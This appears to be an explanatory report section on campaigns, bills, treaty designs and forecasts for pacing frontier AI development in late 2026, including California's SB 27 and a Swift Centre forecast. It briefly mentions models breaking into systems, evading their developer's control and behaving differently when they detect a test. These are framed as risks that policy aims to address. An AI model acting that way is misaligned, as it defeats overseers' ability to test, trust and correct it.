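A small change in the same direction followed a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The researchers had no comparison group, so they couldn't rule out other causes.

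The disruptive group itself usually loses support. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that tactics such as blocking roads reduced support for the movement that used them. The benefit to moderates also depends on whether people can tell the groups apart. Few voters know the difference between PauseAI and StopAI, and the similar names add to the confusion, so a blockade by one might reduce support for both.

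### The 3.5 per cent rule

Activists often cite a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that no government had survived once 3.5 per cent of its population took part in a campaign against it. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The finding came from her research with Maria Stephan on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About half of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

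All of these campaigns tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They could succeed because rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and fall when enough of them stop obeying. People who want to limit AI need a government, and perhaps several, to stay in power and enforce the limit for years, so they can't work out from this data how many marchers would be enough.

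Even for revolutions, the 3.5 per cent threshold is only a pattern. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and most successful non-violent campaigns never reached the threshold. Large crowds may also gather because a government already looks weak. Policy campaigns can win with far fewer people when the law lets them decide an issue directly, as the opponents of data centres showed.

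### From an answer to a law

Quinnipiac found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Similar shares of Americans have long supported background checks for all gun buyers in polls, but a 2013 bill to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate when it needed 60, and Maine's voters narrowly rejected a similar measure in 2016. People answering a poll judge an idea, but opponents can attack the details of a bill, and the people who care most may oppose it.

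In an experiment in Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for citizens to phone randomly chosen state legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and found that the calls raised the chance of a supporting vote by about 12 percentage points. This suggests that volunteers who call their representatives for PauseAI and ControlAI may achieve more than polls of the public imply. But the anti-bullying bill didn't threaten any company's main business, and AI companies can afford to lobby against limits on their work.

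A similar experiment on companies' training schedules would be hard to interpret because there are so few companies. Suppose campaigners wrote to three of six leading companies, chosen at random, and only those three slowed down. If three of the six were going to slow down anyway, there would be a one in twenty chance that the campaigners had picked those three. The companies also watch one another, so a letter to one could affect what its rivals did.

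## Binding limits: bills, international agreements and the forecast odds

In early December 2026, no American law or international agreement limited how fast companies could improve frontier AI. Pressure from staff, campaigners and the summer's accidents had led to voluntary promises and a growing number of bills, only a few of which would limit the speed of AI research.

### Promises without legal force

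On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, frontier developers should have four layers of controls and audits:

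1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and break-ins by the models themselves.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

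A company could meet all four conditions and still use its newest model to build the next one as fast as possible. But the accord could make a later speed limit easier to enforce, because auditors would already be examining the companies.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's wording leaves room for later laws, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". For the third layer, the government has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

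The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

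### California's speed limit

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. These laws help outsiders see the risks but don't limit the pace of research.

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

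Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, warn that only research on models above that size counts towards the $1 billion. A company could therefore try to escape the law by shifting research to smaller models. They also found weaknesses in enforcement:

- Companies would have to report how they divide their compute, but independent checks of these reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The regulator could not audit companies in the meantime.
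- The maximum fine for each violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The bill leaves the percentage blank. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford after raising $107 billion in November.

A cap on the share of compute also weakens as a company buys more chips. In the earlier example, a 15 per cent cap cut a company's research compute to less than a quarter of its old level. If the company's total compute doubled every year, its research compute would return to that level in just over two years. The bill partly addresses this. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum share for safety.

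The legislature would have to act very quickly. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that its session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Under the state constitution, legislators normally can't act on a bill for 30 days after its introduction. Most new laws take effect the following January at the earliest, so an April start would require an urgency measure, which needs two thirds of both houses. The new governor, Xavier Becerra, could still veto it. His predecessor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a less ambitious AI safety bill in 2024.

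Two other Californian bills, AB 1 and SB 11, take a different approach. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess and address the risk of runaway self-improvement before using a model internally or releasing it. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, state-assigned evaluators would oversee developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AB 1 to pass in a similar form and calls SB 11 "an outright moratorium". KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium in the package as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI. A temporary moratorium would only delay an intelligence explosion.

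Mowshowitz also supports SB 27, though he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed the bills. One OpenAI employee supported most of SB 27 but worried about limits on a company's share of compute.

### Bills in Congress

Early in December, members of Congress published three bills that would create a federal regulator for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards before companies use them internally or release them. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to research. CAISI could also require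 human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The other two bills rely on independent organisations to test models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. A company could still use an unlicensed model for its own research, so the licence would do more to protect the public than to slow an intelligence explosion. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

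| Measure | Main limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 27, California | Research compute cap and waiting period, sizes not set | Introduced 7 December |
| AB 1, California | Safety checks and emergency suspension of models | Introduced 7 December |
| SB 11, California | Moratorium | Introduced 7 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal limits on capability growth or research inputs | Discussion draft |
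| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and power to block dangerous models | Introduced in July; revised in December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on developing superintelligence | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act | Federal rules that override state rules on development | Discussion draft from June |
| Anthropic's draft | Court orders against imminently dangerous models | No public sponsor; Anthropic plans to revise it |

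The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses but will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to enact them.

Two Democrats and one Republican are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. When they published an outline in November, they were still asking experts to comment, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Most of the act's rules would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those rules would not apply until July 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to have automated AI research by then. But the government could issue emergency orders to stop dangerous models almost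 immediately after the act became law.

Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the development of superintelligence. A ban would prevent an intelligence explosion if it lasted and other countries had similar rules. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only have CAISI track how much AI research AI can do. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill responds directly to the July staff letter, so the letter has had a documented effect on proposed legislation.

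### Whether federal law would override California's

In June, Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reports a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about advanced AI. If Congress passed this version, companies could escape California's speed limit, SB 27, without facing a federal one.

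*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the first version of the FRONTIER Act came from that draft. The bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, sponsors had changed their approach, and none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not joined Trahan's revised version, so he may still prefer a national rule.

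Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025), Becker accused him of putting "lives at risk". An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit could delay one. A delay of a few months could matter as much as losing the case if the law is meant to work in the spring of 2027.

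### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. A federal judge would decide whether to halt a model (BagheeraAltered, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, 2026). The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reports.

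Such a law would do little to stop an intelligence explosion. AI that makes research faster doesn't necessarily threaten anyone immediately, and by the time the government could prove an imminent catastrophe, the explosion might be well under way. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

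Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected policies it had supported since June, but promised to revise it after the criticism, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On 7 December Amodei admitted mistakes and said he had not read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that his staff wrote it after requests from congressional offices and went beyond their task.

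In his November essay, Amodei proposed much stricter principles for a law, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The revised draft will show whether Anthropic also lobbies for such limits.

### Two designs for an international agreement

American limits would not bind China. A treaty the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2025 would have the United States and China lead a group of countries in halting dangerous AI development. Members would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

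Inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were used for. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses about 40 per cent of that, so 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level. A small hidden cluster therefore could not break the limit quickly.

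Better AI methods would weaken this protection, as they would any fixed limit on compute, so the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Members would use several kinds of evidence to enforce this ban, because chip tracking can't detect ideas. The limits would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) instead proposes pacing the frontier, which Lifland and colleagues define as controlling when developers may build AI above a given capability level.

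| Question | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What is limited? | Size of training runs, and dangerous research | When AI reaches each level of capability |
| Who joins? | A coalition led by the United States and China | An international coalition, before serious domestic regulation |
| How do members check compliance? | Chip tracking, inspections and evidence about research | Possible methods include audits of how companies use compute |
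| When do limits lift? | When development no longer poses catastrophic risks | As members allow more capable AI |

The institute's treaty could prevent an intelligence explosion for as long as every country that could cause one obeyed it. Pacing could delay or slow an explosion, or prevent one if members never let AI take over AI research. A capability limit would not weaken as methods improved, but inspectors would need to test models that may behave differently when they detect a test.

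Plan A puts the international agreement first, but Lifland and colleagues now think it may be good to start with American rules. They hope SB 27 could provide time to negotiate either kind of lasting slowdown. Starting with American rules is easier to begin because California can act without China, but the limit would apply to American companies and not Chinese ones.

### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

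The American and Chinese governments have taken small steps towards cooperation on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In September 2026, the month of a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised these steps in a footnote to his November essay.

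A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack. It would not limit research or let either country inspect the other's data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. An AI agreement that took nine years would come too late under most of the forecasts described earlier.

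Signs of willingness in Washington are mixed. Trump told AI companies to police themselves on the same day he promised not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei wants American officials to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The restrictions could give China a reason to negotiate, or they could convince its government that the United States only wants to stay ahead.

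Smuggling would complicate any agreement based on counting chips. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Inspectors would have to find smuggled chips before they could confirm that China was staying within a limit.

### The Swift Centre forecast

On 8 December 2026, the day after California's bills appeared, the investment group Macroscopic Ventures published a forecast of how likely deliberate pacing was to delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by at least 1, 6, 12 or 24 months. At its request, the Swift Centre, an organisation of professional forecasters, had estimated the odds for pacing ordered by the American government and for deliberate pacing of any kind, including voluntary steps.

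They gave a 19 per cent chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay TED-AI by a year or more, as Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Oscar calculates a median delay of about four months from the panel's combined answers. This puts limits on the odds for other lengths:

| Delay of at least | Chance from any deliberate pacing |
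|---|---|
| 1 month | More than 50% |
| 4 months | About 50% |
| 6 months | Between 19% and 50% |
| 12 months | 19% |
| 24 months | Very roughly 3% to 15% |

The last row uses the forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years. These ranged from 17 to 80 per cent, and the table multiplies both figures by 19 per cent.

Some forecasters thought existing safety measures had already caused a one-month delay. They were less sure that the government would order one. Four put the chance of a government-ordered delay of at least a month at 25 to 30 per cent, and four at 55 to 70 per cent. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner, which would leave officials less time to act.

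Longer delays would probably require government action, because a voluntary slowdown has to include more than one or two companies. The forecasters thought governments would be more likely to act after AI had caused a catastrophe. They also expected states to be more likely than the federal government to try pacing, but less able to cause a long delay. Much of their disagreement about long delays came from different views on how quickly China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too.

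### How a 19 per cent chance moves the median date

Oscar added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which assume no more pacing than in the recent past. The median date for TED-AI moved back by seven to nine months. This shift is much longer than the panel's median delay of four months because the median date depends on long delays as well as typical ones.

In an invented example that fits the panel's figures, half of all possible futures have a delay of one month, 31 per cent have seven months and 19 per cent have 28 months. The average is:

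0.50 × 1 + 0.31 × 7 + 0.19 × 28 ≈ 8 months

The 28-month delays happen in fewer than one future in five but supply two thirds of this average.

If TED-AI were equally likely to arrive in any month of the next six years without pacing, the median arrival would be month 36. Adding the delays lowers the chance of TED-AI by month 36 to 39 per cent and moves the median to month 44. In this example the median moves by the average delay, eight months, because a longer delay pushes more of the possible arrival dates past any given month. If the longest delays were seven months instead of 28, the median would move by only four months.

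The shift of seven to nine months in the median also depends on uncertainty about when TED-AI would otherwise arrive. If the exact month were known, the median would move by the median delay, about four months. The larger shift does not mean that people should expect a delay that long, because the delay is shorter than about four months in half of the futures.

Oscar's calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI would arrive early or late, although he expects governments to have a better chance of passing strong laws if it would arrive late. If the delays in the example were half as long when TED-AI was due in the first three years, and one and a half times as long when it was due later, the average delay would still be eight months, but the median arrival date would move by only about five. The calculation may also count some delay twice, because the original forecasts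 already allow for recent levels of pacing, and some panellists included the month of delay they attributed to existing measures.

### What the panel's design leaves open

The panel forecast only the delay to TED-AI, so its answers don't distinguish a later start to automated research from slower progress once it has begun. The longest delay in the question was two years, so the answers also can't distinguish a two-year pause from a permanent ban. The forecasts therefore don't include a probability that anyone will prevent an intelligence explosion.

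The 19 per cent also covers every cause of deliberate pacing. The panel did not estimate how much of it would come from protests, staff letters or a company's own concerns. Finding out would take a second forecast that assumed, for example, that all campaigning stopped tomorrow. A catastrophe could also make pacing more likely, even without campaigning. Oscar adds that dangerous AI would tend to cause more of these warning catastrophes, so the futures without pacing may be somewhat safer than they seem.

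A short pause could also lead to a longer one. Oscar suggests that the forecasters may have underestimated this possibility, because even a brief pause could give governments time to recognise the danger and agree on a law.

Even after TED-AI arrives, nobody will be able to measure the delay directly. Researchers will have to estimate when it would have arrived without pacing, using models like the ones that produced today's forecasts.
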